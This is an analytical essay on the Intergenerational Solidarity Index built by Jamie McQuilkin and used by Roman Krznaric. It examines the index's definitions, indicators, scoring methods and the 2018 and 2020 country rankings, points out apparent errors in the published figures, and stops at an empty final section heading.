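# Roman Krznaric and the Intergenerational Solidarity Index

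## Why the index was made and what it tries to measure

The Intergenerational Solidarity Index scores countries on how much they provide for the wellbeing of future generations. Jamie McQuilkin, an interdisciplinary scientist, built it from national statistics. Its best-known user is Roman Krznaric, an Australian-born social philosopher who lives in Oxford. In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), Krznaric argues that humankind, and the wealthy countries above all, has "colonised the future" by treating it as a place to dump ecological damage and technological risk. He offers six ways to think further ahead, and uses the index to compare countries and to argue that democracies plan for the long term better than autocracies.

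McQuilkin first developed the index in a 2015 thesis at the University of Iceland. The thesis is probably *Intergenerational solidarity, human values and our attitudes to the future*, which appears in the university's list of master's theses in environment and natural resources for that year, though the list gives no authors. He condensed the work into an article, *Doing Justice to the Future*, which the peer-reviewed *Intergenerational Justice Review* published in 2018. A heavily revised version appeared in *The Good Ancestor*, with analysis by McQuilkin and Krznaric.

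The work won the Demography Prize for 2016/17, although Krznaric's web page *About the Index* gives the prize as the 2018 Intergenerational Justice Prize. The same two foundations awarded both prizes, in alternate years, which may explain the mix-up. The Intergenerational Foundation's *Academic Prizes* lists McQuilkin as first of four winners of the 2016/17 Demography Prize, whose topic was measuring intergenerational justice. The 2017/18 Intergenerational Justice Prize was about young people in political parties and trade unions, and the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations names other people as its winners. According to a note in the journal's issue *Measuring Intergenerational Justice for Public Policy (Part II)* (2018), an earlier version of the article won the prize.

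McQuilkin starts his case for the index with an old suspicion that each generation cares less about the future than the one before. He quotes the French writer Laugier, who complained in 1755 that the builders of his day doubted their work would last three centuries. Researchers need a measure to test such complaints, and with it they could also ask which cultures and institutions leave more behind, and why. The idea came to him in an oak wood in Wales where, he writes, foresters have planted trees in 150-year rotations for at least a thousand years.

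### What counts as solidarity

McQuilkin defines intergenerational solidarity as investments or sacrifices "intended to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations". Including people not yet born is a fairly new use of the word "intergenerational", which usually meant between old and young people until Rio+20, the United Nations conference on sustainable development in 2012. A government that moves money from pensions to child benefit changes the balance between people who are all alive now. Finland's nuclear waste repository at Onkalo, which its planners expect to hold the waste safely for 10,000 years, is mostly for people who will be born after today's voters have died. The distinction is not absolute, because McQuilkin also counts the schooling and health of living children, which he treats as things they carry forward.

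Solidarity is also not the same as intergenerational justice. McQuilkin thinks it is impossible to define a fair share in advance, because nobody knows what future people will want, how many of them there will be or what means they will have. Countries can still be compared by what they hand on. He defines solidarity as how a generation acts on its own impression of what is just. A country could therefore come top of the index and still leave its descendants less than it owes them. In his conclusion he calls solidarity "the yardstick for intergenerational justice", which is a stronger claim than his definition supports.

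To make the definition measurable, McQuilkin treats investments and sacrifices as changes in inherited capital, which includes buildings and machines, people's health and skills, nature, knowledge and institutions. Changes matter more than the total because a country can be rich through its ancestors' efforts while running down what they left. He also considers how stable the capital is. A house built with solidarity in mind, for example, would be sturdy, easy to repair, adaptable to new uses and recyclable at the end of its life. But this kind of stability depends on the particular house, forest or institution, and McQuilkin sees no way to add it up for a whole country, so the index deals mainly with the value of capital.

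He uses national statistics because comparable figures don't exist for companies, civil society organisations, individuals or even governments on their own. He thinks national figures probably tend to reflect what governments care about, but households and firms shape them too, so the data don't support treating a country's score as a verdict on its government.

The index is also meant to measure proportional solidarity, "from each nation according to its ability to give". The poorest countries have to put survival first, and McQuilkin points to the high social discount rates that their governments and those of other developing countries tend to set. A social discount rate is the percentage by which a government marks down a benefit for each year it lies in the future, so a high rate makes distant benefits count for little. Without some adjustment for income, an index of giving would largely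 measure wealth. McQuilkin adjusts for income directly in only one of his nine indicators, child mortality, which he compares with the level that a country's income would predict.

A harder problem is that the definition concerns what people intend, while statistics record only what happened. McQuilkin himself notes that many countries with low carbon emissions per person are simply poor. He also points out that Norway, Paraguay, Iceland and Tajikistan score very well on low-carbon energy largely because they have good sites for hydroelectric dams and small populations, and that storms in Sweden and beetles in Canada have destroyed forest that no one chose to cut down. The figures can also miss a costly plan for the future that fails or has not yet had time to work.

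McQuilkin describes the index as a practical measure of something that otherwise couldn't be measured, and says it is not meant to be precise. He suggests that later research could compare the scores with surveys of how people think about the future, which would at least test whether the two are correlated. Until someone does that, a score is decent evidence of what a country is passing on but weak evidence of why. He intended the index to help researchers find the causes of solidarity, but the scores partly reflect rivers and rainfall, so if researchers use them this way, some of what they find will be the effects of geography.

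### Earlier measures

The psychologist Tim Kasser made an earlier attempt in a 2011 paper on cultural values and long-term policy, using four statistics: advertising to children, carbon dioxide emissions, parental leave and child wellbeing. McQuilkin thought a better index could serve studies like Kasser's. He considered similar statistics for his own index but rejected them. According to Krznaric's page, there is little evidence that maternity leave laws benefit children rather than their parents, and too few countries have figures on advertising to children, child wellbeing or emissions from consumption.

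The World Bank's adjusted net savings has much wider coverage, with figures for 173 countries and groups of countries. It starts from a country's gross saving, adds public spending on education, and subtracts the wear on buildings and machines, the depletion of natural resources and the damage from carbon dioxide and particulate pollution. An imaginary country that saves 25% of its national income, spends another 4% on education, and loses 12% to wear, 6% to depletion and 2% to pollution would have adjusted net savings of 9%. A negative figure would mean that the country was using up the wealth it had inherited.

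McQuilkin mainly objects that this method converts everything into dollars, and so assumes that one kind of capital can replace another, an assumption economists call "weak sustainability". A country that destroys a forest and spends the same value on schools shows no net loss, even if later generations need the forest. McQuilkin also cites a finding that adjusted net savings is only weakly related to infant mortality and to the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, education and income. He still kept adjusted net savings as one of his nine indicators, but treats it as a measure of economic wealth alone.

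The closest forerunner is the Intergenerational Justice Index in Pieter Vanhuysse's *Intergenerational Justice in Aging Societies* (2013), which compares 29 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It has four components:

- the ecological footprint, meaning the area of land and water that a country needs to produce what it consumes and absorb the waste;
- child poverty, which Vanhuysse also sets against poverty among the elderly;
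- public debt per child;
- the bias of social spending towards the elderly, adjusted for the age of the population.

Estonia ranked highest and the United States lowest. Public debt was about $6,400 per child in Estonia, compared with $794,000 in Japan. The United States had the highest child poverty rate, at 21%, and the second-largest ecological footprint. Vanhuysse stresses that the index is a snapshot. A low score would mean little if a country could somehow guarantee its young people much better results in the future.

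Vanhuysse's index had two drawbacks for McQuilkin's purposes. Child poverty and the spending bias both concern people who are alive now, so half of the index measures a different relationship from the one he was interested in. The data were also too thin to cover the whole OECD, and Vanhuysse had to leave out five member countries, including Iceland. Krznaric's page adds that the balance of spending between old and young may reflect how a country funds its pensions more than its priorities. It also argues that government debt is hard to compare between federal and non-federal states and is no sign of short-termism. The claim about short-termism is open to dispute, since future taxpayers inherit the debt.

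### How a composite index works

A composite index combines several statistics into a single score. They come in different units, so the first step is to put them on a common scale. McQuilkin's standard formula is:

score = 100 × (observed value − minimum) / (target − minimum)

Suppose an index has only two statistics, the share of children vaccinated and the national saving rate. A vaccination rate of 60% scores 0 and a rate of 100% scores 100. Saving 0% of national income scores 0 and saving 20% scores 100. Country A has moderate scores on both, while Country B vaccinates nearly everyone and saves almost nothing.

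| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 80%, score 50 | 96%, score 90 |
| Saving | 10%, score 50 | 2%, score 10 |
| Ordinary mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |

The countries tie on the ordinary mean, which adds the two scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root, or the nth root when there are n scores. For Country B, that is the square root of 900, which is 30. McQuilkin gives a more extreme example, in which eight indicators score 100 and the ninth scores 1. The geometric mean is then only 60, while the ordinary mean is 89. A single zero would make the whole score zero, so he replaces zeros with ones.

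McQuilkin chose the geometric mean for the same reason that he distrusted adjusted net savings. If savings cannot replace forests, a high score for savings should not cancel out a terrible score for forests. But this method makes the results depend heavily on where the scale begins. If saving in the example scored 0 at −5% instead of 0%, Country B's score for saving would rise from 10 to 28, and its geometric mean from 30 to about 50. Country A would have about 55, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 5 without any change in either country. McQuilkin accepts that the benchmarks need closer scrutiny under this method, and that scores make sense only as comparisons between countries. He gives every indicator the same weight because there is no clear theory of which matters most.

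### Choosing the statistics

McQuilkin drew up a long list of candidates and cut it down with six criteria, which he adapted from existing guidance on composite indexes:

- Theoretical relevance: an indicator needs a strong link to human wellbeing and to the way a country shares resources between generations.
- Coverage: the index must take in more than 100 countries with over 90% of the world's population, and must separate them in a meaningful way.
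- Comprehensiveness: economic, environmental and social matters count equally, no single statistic dominates, and few countries have gaps.
- Transparency: the indicators are few, and readers can see the sources, assumptions and calculations.
- Source quality: the data come from respected bodies that use standard methods and give open access.
- Future-proofing: those bodies have committed themselves to regular updates.

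In their *Editorial* (2018), Tremmel, Lenk, Mason and colleagues praise Krznaric's transparency, saying he sets out his premises, definitions and data more clearly than other makers of indexes do.

Krznaric's page lists 21 statistics that McQuilkin rejected for either the first index or the revision, at least nine of them partly or wholly because of a shortage of data. One of the nine is the social discount rate, which is probably the closest thing to a government's own statement of how much the future counts. Including it might therefore have narrowed the gap between intention and outcome, but many countries publish no rate, and in some the rate differs between departments. McQuilkin left it out with regret in 2018 and named it as a priority for further research. The revised index also omits it.

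## The first published index, 2018

The 2018 index combines nine indicators, three for each of its environmental, economic and social dimensions. It ranks 120 countries, which together have 92% of the world's population. Most of the indicators average the latest five years of data to smooth out unusually good and bad years. The countries without enough data to be ranked tend to be very small, or in sub-Saharan Africa or the Middle East.

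### The nine indicators

McQuilkin converts most of the statistics to a scale from 0 to 100 with his standard formula, which uses a minimum and a target for each. The current account, for example, is roughly what a country earns from abroad minus what it pays abroad. Its minimum is a deficit of 10% of GDP and its target is 0%, so a country with a 3% deficit scores 100 × (−3 + 10) / (0 + 10) = 70. Values worse than the minimum score 0 and values better than the target score 100, so a country with a surplus scores the same as one with a balanced account.

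| Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 100 | Reason for including it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental: net forest loss, from satellite images | Loss of 10% or more | No net loss | People who plant or protect trees rarely live to see the full benefit | Plantations count as forest, and storm damage counts as loss |
| Environmental: carbon footprint per person, including imported goods | No fixed floor: doubling the footprint halves the score | 0.6 global hectares or less | Emissions help people now and do damage for thousands of years | Poor countries score well because they are poor |
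| Environmental: share of energy from hydroelectric, nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power | 0% | 100% | Energy infrastructure lasts for decades, and delay passes the cost on | Geography matters a lot, and biofuels don't count |
| Economic: adjusted net savings | 0% of national income or less | 20% or more | Saving puts off consumption | It treats all kinds of capital as interchangeable |
| Economic: current account balance | Deficit of 10% of GDP or more | Balance or surplus | A country covers a deficit by borrowing or selling assets | Borrowing to invest looks the same as borrowing to consume |
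| Economic: inequality of private wealth | One person owns everything | Everyone owns the same | Wealth improves wellbeing only if people share it fairly | Public housing, health care and education don't count |
| Social: pupils per teacher in state primary schools | 50 or more | 10 or fewer | Adults pay now for benefits that take 10 to 20 years to arrive | A country with many children may have a high ratio whatever its priorities |
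| Social: fertility rate, adjusted for deaths before age five | No fixed floor: a rate of 7.2 scores about 6 | 1.8 children per woman | Very high and very low rates both strain institutions | One ideal rate applies to every country |
| Social: child mortality compared with what income predicts | 50% above the prediction | 50% below the prediction | Health is part of what children carry forward | Tiny differences decide the scores of rich countries |

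McQuilkin scored low-carbon energy by taking the square root of its share, so a country with 25% scores 50. He did this to help countries that invest in clean energy but lack Norway's hydropower resources.

The forest figures that McQuilkin calls annual are almost certainly totals for twelve years. He writes that Sweden lost 4.1% of its forest a year and Paraguay 16.8%. His data come from *High-Resolution Global Maps of 21st-Century Forest Cover Change* (2013), in which Hansen, Potapov and colleagues mapped the forest that each country lost and gained between 2000 and 2012. At 16.8% a year, Paraguay would have lost almost nine-tenths of its forest in that time. The country table in Mongabay's *Powered by Google, high resolution forest map reveals massive deforestation worldwide* (2013) shows that Paraguay had a net loss of 37,448 square kilometres. That is about 18% of the roughly 210,000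 square kilometres it had in 2000, according to Mongabay's *Chart* (2012). Larsen (2017), in a master's project at Duke University, gives a similar figure of 19.7% for 2000 to 2015. Hansen and colleagues found only 11 countries that lost more than 1% a year.

The mistake doesn't affect any scores, since McQuilkin mislabels the benchmark in the same way, but it does change what a zero means. A country scores zero by losing a tenth of its forest in twelve years, or a little under 1% a year, rather than a tenth every year.

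Sweden shows another difficulty with the satellite data. According to CIFOR, a forestry research centre, about 1% of Swedish tree cover disappeared in 2013, but the remaining trees grew more than enough to make up for it. Hansen's maps record new forest as a gain but not the growth of existing trees. Sweden's score of 59 may therefore reflect its cycle of felling and replanting more than any decline in its forests.

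### Debatable benchmarks

The carbon footprint is the area of land needed to absorb a person's emissions, measured in hectares of average productivity. McQuilkin derives his target of 0.6 hectares from world averages. People were using 2.6 hectares per person for all purposes, including 1.4 for carbon, while the planet could supply only 1.8. If the whole reduction of 0.8 has to come from carbon, the target is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

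Most countries that meet this target are poor. In McQuilkin's table, Burundi, Niger and Haiti score 100, while Sweden scores 22 and the United States 14. The rank correlation between carbon scores and income per person is −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. McQuilkin considered a correction that measured how much GDP a country produces within its quota of 0.6 hectares, but left it out for simplicity. This was an odd choice, because he wanted to measure giving in proportion to ability.

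The ideal fertility rate of 1.8 comes from Striessnig and Lutz (2014), in *How does education change the relationship between fertility and age-dependency*. They ran thousands of simulations of the European Union and China to find the rate that would leave workers with the lightest burden of children and pensioners. Schooling counted as a cost in childhood but made people more productive as adults. By 2100 the best rate was 1.79 for the EU and 1.68 for China. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions:

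- If school enrolment rates stop rising, the best rates are 1.98 and 1.90.
- If the EU's retirement ages don't rise with life expectancy, its best rate is 2.05.
- If greenhouse gas emissions get a weight of 20% in the calculation, the best rates fall to 1.51 and 1.41.

The simulations leave out migration. Striessnig and Lutz call their results "very tentative" and suggest a range of 1.5 to 1.8. McQuilkin takes the top of the range, which he considers the cautious choice, and applies it to all 120 countries. His scores reverse their suggestion that fertility is about right in Germany and Austria and may be too high in France and the United States. Germany scores 65, Austria 68, France 81 and the United States 91.

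He also penalises small departures much more than the simulations justify. When the EU's fertility rate falls from 1.79 to 1.51, the ratio of dependants to workers rises only from 0.684 to 0.695, but a country at 1.51 loses about a quarter of its points. McQuilkin concedes that 1.8 is unfair to countries where birth rates have only begun to fall. Nigeria, for example, scores 11 and Niger scores 7.

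The child mortality indicator is easier to defend. For each year McQuilkin fits a curve to the incomes and child death rates of all countries, and reads off the rate that a country's income would predict. Income explains about 75% of the variation. For Iceland, with $44,200 per person, he predicts 5.3 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births, and the actual rate in 2012 was 2.2. That is 42% of the prediction, or 58% below it. A country that matches its prediction scores 50, and each percentage point below adds one point, so Iceland would have 108 if the scale did not stop at 100. (The equation in the article actually predicts about 6.5 deaths, not 5.3, but Iceland scores 100 either way.)

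This adjustment lets a poor country score well. Eritrea had 51.6 deaths per 1,000, about half the number expected for its income, and would score close to 100 if it were among the 120 countries. A country as rich as Iceland would score 0 with only 8 deaths per 1,000. Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan all score 0, perhaps because oil can raise a country's income faster than its government can improve health care.

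For wealth, the target is perfect equality, which McQuilkin thinks is unachievable and perhaps undesirable. He uses it because there is no better figure in the research. The ranking would be the same if he had instead given 100 to Slovakia, the most equal country, which actually scores 80. Every country's inequality score would rise by a quarter and, under the geometric mean, every total would rise by about 2.5%.

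The meaning of the wealth scores is a bigger problem. McQuilkin argues that equal wealth probably indicates strong institutions and long-term planning. But in his table Denmark scores 21, below the United States on 28, while Ethiopia and Pakistan both score 61. The scores use Credit Suisse estimates, which cover only private wealth, and Danes may have less reason to build it up because the state provides so much. Wealth inequality is also the only indicator that does not correlate significantly with the final ranking.

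### From nine scores to one

The total is the geometric mean of the nine scores, with zeros counted as ones. One zero lowers an otherwise perfect country's total from 100 to about 60 (the ninth root of 100⁸), two lower it to 36, and three to 22. For the 19 countries with too little forest to measure, McQuilkin gives carbon and energy a sixth of the weight each, so the environment still counts for a third of the total.

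Zeros therefore explain much of the lower half of the ranking. In McQuilkin's table, each of the bottom 38 countries has at least one zero, and none of the top 46 does. Greece has a zero for savings and a total of 32. If its adjusted net savings had been 2% of national income, its total would have been about 42, higher than that of the United States.

McQuilkin uses Paraguay to show how the method works. Paraguay scores 100 for its carbon footprint, its energy and its current account, but 0 for its forests. He writes that its total is 32 and would have been 50 with Brazil's rate of forest loss. Elsewhere he gives the total as 36, and the table lists it as 37. The formula gives 36.9, so the table is right, and with Brazil's forest score the total would have been 57. The 32 and the 50 are consistent with each other and may be left over from an earlier draft. The 36 is Panama's score, and he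 probably mixed up the two countries.

### The ranking

The mean total is 40. McQuilkin reports a median of 42, though his table gives 41. The table below shows some of the countries, with an average for each dimension.

| Rank | Country | Environmental | Economic | Social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway | 72 | 70 | 93 | 78 |
| 2 | Costa Rica | 70 | 56 | 86 | 70 |
| 3 | Vietnam | 51 | 76 | 80 | 68 |
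| 6 | Nepal | 54 | 81 | 65 | 66 |
| 62 | United States | 30 | 39 | 55 | 40 |
| 120 | Mongolia | 4 | 8 | 36 | 10 |

The United States scores well below the OECD average of 54. Besides its carbon footprint and unequal wealth, it has low savings, and far more of its young children die than would be expected for its income. Mongolia scores zero on forests, energy and the current account. The leading countries rank highly more because of schools, health and saving than because of the environment. The top tenth of countries average 83 on the social dimension and 55 on the environmental one.

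Norway's lead depends partly on a doubtful carbon figure. Its carbon score of 75 corresponds to a footprint of 0.8 hectares per person, the same as Jamaica's, whereas Sweden's score of 22 corresponds to 2.7. Two neighbours with similar standards of living seem unlikely to differ so much. McQuilkin also uses Norway's figure for Iceland, which had none of its own. With Sweden's carbon score, Norway would total about 68 and Costa Rica would be first.

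### Confucian heritage, constitutions and income

McQuilkin compares the average totals of several groups of countries. The four that he classes as Confucian (Vietnam, China, South Korea and Japan) average 63, and the five Nordic countries average 61. He takes this as some evidence that Confucian culture encourages people to think long-term.

The evidence is weak. He leaves out Singapore, where most people are of Chinese descent. It scores 23, and including it would have made the Confucian average 55. Without Iceland, where savings had collapsed after the financial crisis, the Nordic average would have been 64. All four Confucian countries also score the full 100 for their current accounts, and three of them have very high savings, which could owe as much to economic policy as to Confucian values. Two of the four are communist states. Japan also benefits because the index, unlike Vanhuysse's,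 leaves out public debt.

Mentioning future generations in a constitution seems to make no difference to a country's score. The 28 ranked countries that do so score 42 on average, about the same as the average for all countries, and McQuilkin concludes that such clauses are largely irrelevant to what countries do. The group includes Norway, with 78, and Uganda, with 13, so a clause does not guarantee a high score. But an average can't show whether Uganda would have scored even lower without its clause. To find out, researchers would need to compare countries that are otherwise alike, or follow the same countries before and after they changed their constitutions. The 2018 index covers only one period, but McQuilkin hoped that regular updates would make it possible to follow countries over time.

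Income per person predicts 22% of the variance in countries' ranks by total score, a figure that comes from squaring the rank correlation of 0.466. McQuilkin thinks much of the link comes from the low scores of sub-Saharan Africa, where the average is 21. He is unsure what causes it, since rich countries may find it easier to give, but countries that plan ahead may also become rich.

Income is linked much more strongly to some single indicators than the 22% suggests. In McQuilkin's correlations, richer countries tend to do far better on pupils per teacher (0.86) and fertility (0.70), and far worse on carbon (−0.86). These effects partly cancel out in the total. Income does not determine a country's rank, however. Nepal came sixth with $694 per person, while Norway had over $100,000.

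## The revised index in The Good Ancestor, 2020

The version in *The Good Ancestor* has ten indicators instead of nine and covers 122 countries with over 91% of the world's population. McQuilkin dates this version to 2019 on the web page for the data, *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*. Nine of the indicators measure much the same things as before. The tenth, fossil fuel production, can only lower a country's score.

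Scores in the two versions are not comparable because the new method tends to give higher scores. The median rose from 41 to 52.5, and the United States rose from 40 to 52.5 but stayed in 62nd place. Ranks are better for comparing the two versions, though they also reflect changes in both the method and the countries.

### What changed

| Part of the index | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Footprint per person; 0.6 hectares or less scores 100 | GDP per hectare of footprint; $25,000 or more scores 100 |
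| Forests | Satellite images; a loss of 10% in twelve years scores 0 | United Nations figures; a loss of 0.25% a year scores 1 |
| Wealth inequality | Gini coefficient of 0 scores 100, and 100 scores 0 | Gini coefficient of 60 or less scores 100, and 90 or more scores 1 |
| Averaging | Geometric mean of all nine indicators | Ordinary mean within each dimension, then geometric mean of the three |
| Fossil fuel production | Not included | Reduces the total |

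The old carbon indicator gave its best scores to countries that were too poor to pollute. The new one divides GDP, adjusted for price differences between countries, by the carbon footprint. It resembles the correction McQuilkin considered and dropped in 2018. His table lists raw figures rather than the score for each indicator, but the scores can be estimated from the benchmarks. Niger falls from 100 to about 47, and Sweden rises from 22 to about 60. But economic growth can hide rising emissions. If a country doubles its GDP while its footprint grows by half, its carbon score rises by a third, even though its descendants inherit more carbon dioxide.

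In 2018 McQuilkin rejected deforestation figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, as unreliable and "superseded by satellite data". He used FAO data for the revised index because, according to Roman Krznaric's page, satellite data still had no national accounts in late 2019.

The FAO relies on what governments report. It also counts felled land as forest if the trees are expected to grow back within five years, so felling and replanting no longer lower Sweden's forest score, which rises from 59 to 100. But the new figures may miss real losses. Côte d'Ivoire scored 8 on the satellite maps and now scores about 98. The two datasets cover different years, but so large an improvement seems unlikely. More than half of the countries now get full marks for forests, compared with 10 out of 120 before, so the indicator is less useful for telling them apart.

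The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 100, where one person owns everything. No country is close to perfect equality of wealth, so the old scale put most of them in a narrow band. The new limits roughly follow the spread of the data, as most of the scales in the revised index do. They widen the gap between Slovakia and the United States from 52 points to about 83.

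McQuilkin changed the averaging so that a country could still do fairly well overall with one terrible indicator. If eight indicators score 100 and the ninth scores 1, the total is now about 87 instead of 60. The change helps Greece, which ranks 37th, up from 77th in 2018, even though its adjusted net savings are still negative. But it also weakens McQuilkin's principle that one kind of capital can't replace another. A country can now make up for lost forests with hydroelectric dams, because both belong to the environmental dimension, though it still can't fully make up for them with savings.

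A smaller change is that the fertility scale now has fixed ends, at half and twice the replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman.

The hydrocarbon penalty has two purposes. Fossil fuels harm future generations directly, and they also give producers money for investments that make them look unusually generous to their descendants. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund built on oil and gas revenue, is the obvious example. Each country gets a production score, from 100 if it produces no fossil fuels to 1 if it produces 1,000 gigajoules or more per person. The rule is:

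final score = average of the dimensions × (production score / 100)^0.1

The small exponent makes the penalty mild for most producers and severe near the limit:

| Country | Production per person, in gigajoules | Reduction under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| China | 75 | 1% |
| United States | 222 | 2% |
| Canada | 467 | 6% |
| Australia | 666 | 10% |
| Saudi Arabia | 946 | 24% |
| Norway | 1,650 | 37% |

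The index penalizes countries for producing fossil fuels but not for burning them, so a country that imports all its oil loses nothing. The penalty is capped, so Qatar, which produces 4,200 gigajoules per person, would lose the same share of its score as Norway.

### Iceland's score, step by step

Iceland came first with 85.7. Its carbon score can be estimated at about 71%, because it produces $17,800 of GDP per hectare of footprint against a target of $25,000. The table below also treats every scale as linear and assumes full marks for child mortality.

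| Dimension | Indicator scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Forests 100, carbon 71, energy 83 | 84.9 |
| Economic | Wealth inequality 57, current account 100, savings 65 | 73.9 |
| Social | Pupils per teacher 100, child mortality 100, fertility 99 | 99.7 |

The geometric mean of the three averages is about 85.5. Iceland produces no fossil fuels, so there is no penalty, and the result is very close to the published score.

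The match is partly luck, however. The same calculation gives Hungary only 73 even with full marks for child mortality, while its published score is 76.2. Sweden and Denmark also come out too low. McQuilkin probably kept the square root he used for clean energy in 2018. With it, Hungary could reach 76.6, and Iceland would have 86.4, or the published 85.7 if its child mortality score were about 93 instead of 100. Estimates of this kind are therefore accurate to within two or three points.

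### The ranking

These are the top ten and bottom five in McQuilkin's table, with seven other countries for comparison.

| Rank | Country | Score | Rank in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iceland | 85.7 | 47 |
| 2 | Sweden | 81.1 | 5 |
| 3 | Nepal | 77.9 | 6 |
| 4 | Switzerland | 77.0 | 13 |
| 5 | Denmark | 76.3 | 37 |
| 6 | Hungary | 76.2 | 9 |
| 7 | France | 75.5 | 8 |
| 8 | Costa Rica | 74.7 | 2 |
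| 9 | Belgium | 74.7 | 14 |
| 10 | Uruguay | 74.5 | 28 |
| 25 | China | 69.8 | 11 |
| 26 | Norway | 67.8 | 1 |
| 28 | Germany | 67.3 | 18 |
| 29 | Japan | 67.0 | 27 |
| 41 | Singapore | 63.0 | 92 |
| 45 | United Kingdom | 61.3 | 32 |
| 62 | United States | 52.5 | 62 |
| 118 | Mauritania | 14.8 | Not ranked |
| 119 | Nigeria | 14.3 | 93 |
| 120 | Angola | 13.9 | 107 |
| 121 | Guinea | 10.1 | 105 |
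| 122 | Benin | 9.3 | 109 |

Many countries' rankings changed considerably. Vietnam fell from third to 21st, partly because it produces only $7,490 of GDP per hectare of footprint. It had full marks for carbon in 2018 and now scores about 30. Mongolia moved from last to 107th.

The five lowest-ranked countries all have between 35 and 50 pupils per primary teacher and a fertility rate above 4.2, where the new scale reaches its minimum. Four of them also have the minimum score for forests. Since the dimensions still combine geometrically, a social average close to zero pulls down the overall score.

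Nepal's third place comes largely from its economic score. Its adjusted net savings are 37.3% of national income, nearly twice the level needed for full marks, and it has a current account surplus. Money sent home by Nepalis working abroad probably contributes a lot to both. Wealth is also shared more equally than in most countries, with a Gini coefficient of 69.9. Together these give Nepal an economic average of about 89, well above Iceland's. It reports no loss of forest and produces almost no fossil fuels. It does less well on schools, with 23 pupils per teacher.

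Nepal's energy figure is harder to accept. The new table says the country gets 40.5% of its energy from renewable and nuclear sources, but its 2018 score of 16 implies a share of less than 3%. The two versions almost certainly measure different things. The new figures come from the US Energy Information Administration, and the most likely explanation is that they leave out most of the firewood that Nepalis burn, which makes hydropower a much larger share of the rest. Finland's share also jumped, from about 20% to 47.5%. With its old energy figure, Nepal would score about 72 and drop out of the top ten.

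### Why Iceland rose

Iceland ranked lowest of the five Nordic countries in 2018, and its rise comes mainly from new data. The first index covered the years after Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, when the country scored zero for savings and had a current account deficit. In the revision, its adjusted net savings average 12.9% of national income and its current account surplus is 4.7% of GDP.

With those two figures in the 2018 formula and everything else unchanged, Iceland's total would have risen from 49 to about 80, ahead of Norway's 78. The new averaging, applied to the old data, would have raised Iceland only to about 70, and Norway would have kept first place with 80.

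*Iceland 2017 Article IV Consultation* (2017), a regular review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes the recovery. National saving rose from 21.5% of GDP in 2013 to 29.3% in 2016, and the current account surplus was between 4% and 8% in each of those years. The IMF directors credited sound economic management and a surge in tourism, with arrivals growing by 40% in 2016 alone. Winding up the failed banks also improved that year's balance by a one-time 2.5% of GDP.

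Icelanders did choose to save much of what they earned, which fits McQuilkin's idea of solidarity. But the tourists were a windfall, and Iceland's concern for its descendants is unlikely to have changed as much in a few years as its rank did.

Iceland also received a forest score for the first time. The 2018 index left its forests out because it has so few trees. With so few, a modest amount of planting can produce a large percentage increase. The new table shows forest growth of 2.7% a year, which earns a score of 100. Without the forest score, Iceland's total would be around 83, still enough for first place.

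### Why Norway fell

Norway fell mainly because of the hydrocarbon penalty, as its other indicators remain excellent. On the same assumptions as for Iceland, it averages about 82 for the environment, 78 for the economy and 97 for the social dimension, for a total of about 85 before the penalty. That would put it level with Iceland, though the estimate is too rough to tell which would come first.

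The revised index also drops Norway's doubtful carbon footprint of 0.8 hectares per person. The new figure of $19,700 per hectare implies a footprint of about three hectares per person, given a price-adjusted income of roughly $60,000 per person. This more believable footprint does not lower Norway's score, because the new indicator measures footprint relative to income, which is high in Norway. Its carbon score is about 79, up from 75.

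The printed rule for the penalty cannot have produced Norway's published score of 67.8. According to Krznaric's page, the lowest production score reduces a country's total by 33%, but 0.01 to the power 0.1 is 0.63, which is a reduction of 37%. Norway is well over the limit of 1,000 gigajoules, so its score before the penalty would have to be 67.8 / 0.63, or about 107, on a scale that stops at 100. Even a reduction of 33% would require a score of 101.

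If Norway scored about 85 before the penalty, it lost about a fifth of its score. This is less than the 24% that Saudi Arabia should lose under the printed rule, although Norway produces far more fossil fuel per person. Countries over the limit may have received a production score of 10 instead of 1, which would multiply their scores by 0.1 to the power 0.1, or 0.79. Qatar's published score of 39.7 also fits a reduction of about a fifth, if its environmental average ignores its missing forest figure. This explanation is only a guess. The table and the description may simply come from different drafts, since McQuilkin describes the index as under active development and asks people to contact him before doing any significant analysis.

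With the full 37% reduction, Norway would have about 54 points and rank around 58th, only a few places above the United States. Without any penalty, it would rank first or second. Its rank depends less on how it treats its descendants than on how severely McQuilkin chose to penalize oil and gas production. No justification is given for the limit of 1,000 gigajoules or the exponent of 0.1.

### Whose future generations?

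The penalty also addresses, in a small way, a problem with the whole index, which is that a country can provide for its own descendants at the expense of people elsewhere. In the method notes, McQuilkin singles out the current account, because one country's surplus implies a deficit somewhere else, and makes the same point about sovereign wealth funds, especially those built on fossil fuels. The citizens of one country get most of the benefit, while the harm falls on the global environment or on the countries whose assets the fund buys.

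According to the notes, some policies of the most long-termist countries in the index are arguably "antisocial, antieconomic or antienvironmental in the global context". McQuilkin accepts that human survival probably requires a broader solidarity, but he finds few examples of it to measure, so he limits the index to solidarity within nations. This restriction is especially significant for environmental indicators, since a country's carbon dioxide emissions affect everyone's descendants.

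Voluntary contributions to the United Nations might have helped as an indicator by giving countries some credit for generosity abroad, but McQuilkin rejected it because the data were inadequate. Besides government debt and the social discount rate, McQuilkin rejected spending on research and development, because countries divide it so differently between the state and private firms. Research is one of the clearest ways to leave something useful to people who are not yet born, but the revised index does not measure it directly.

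## How Krznaric uses the index, from 2020 to now

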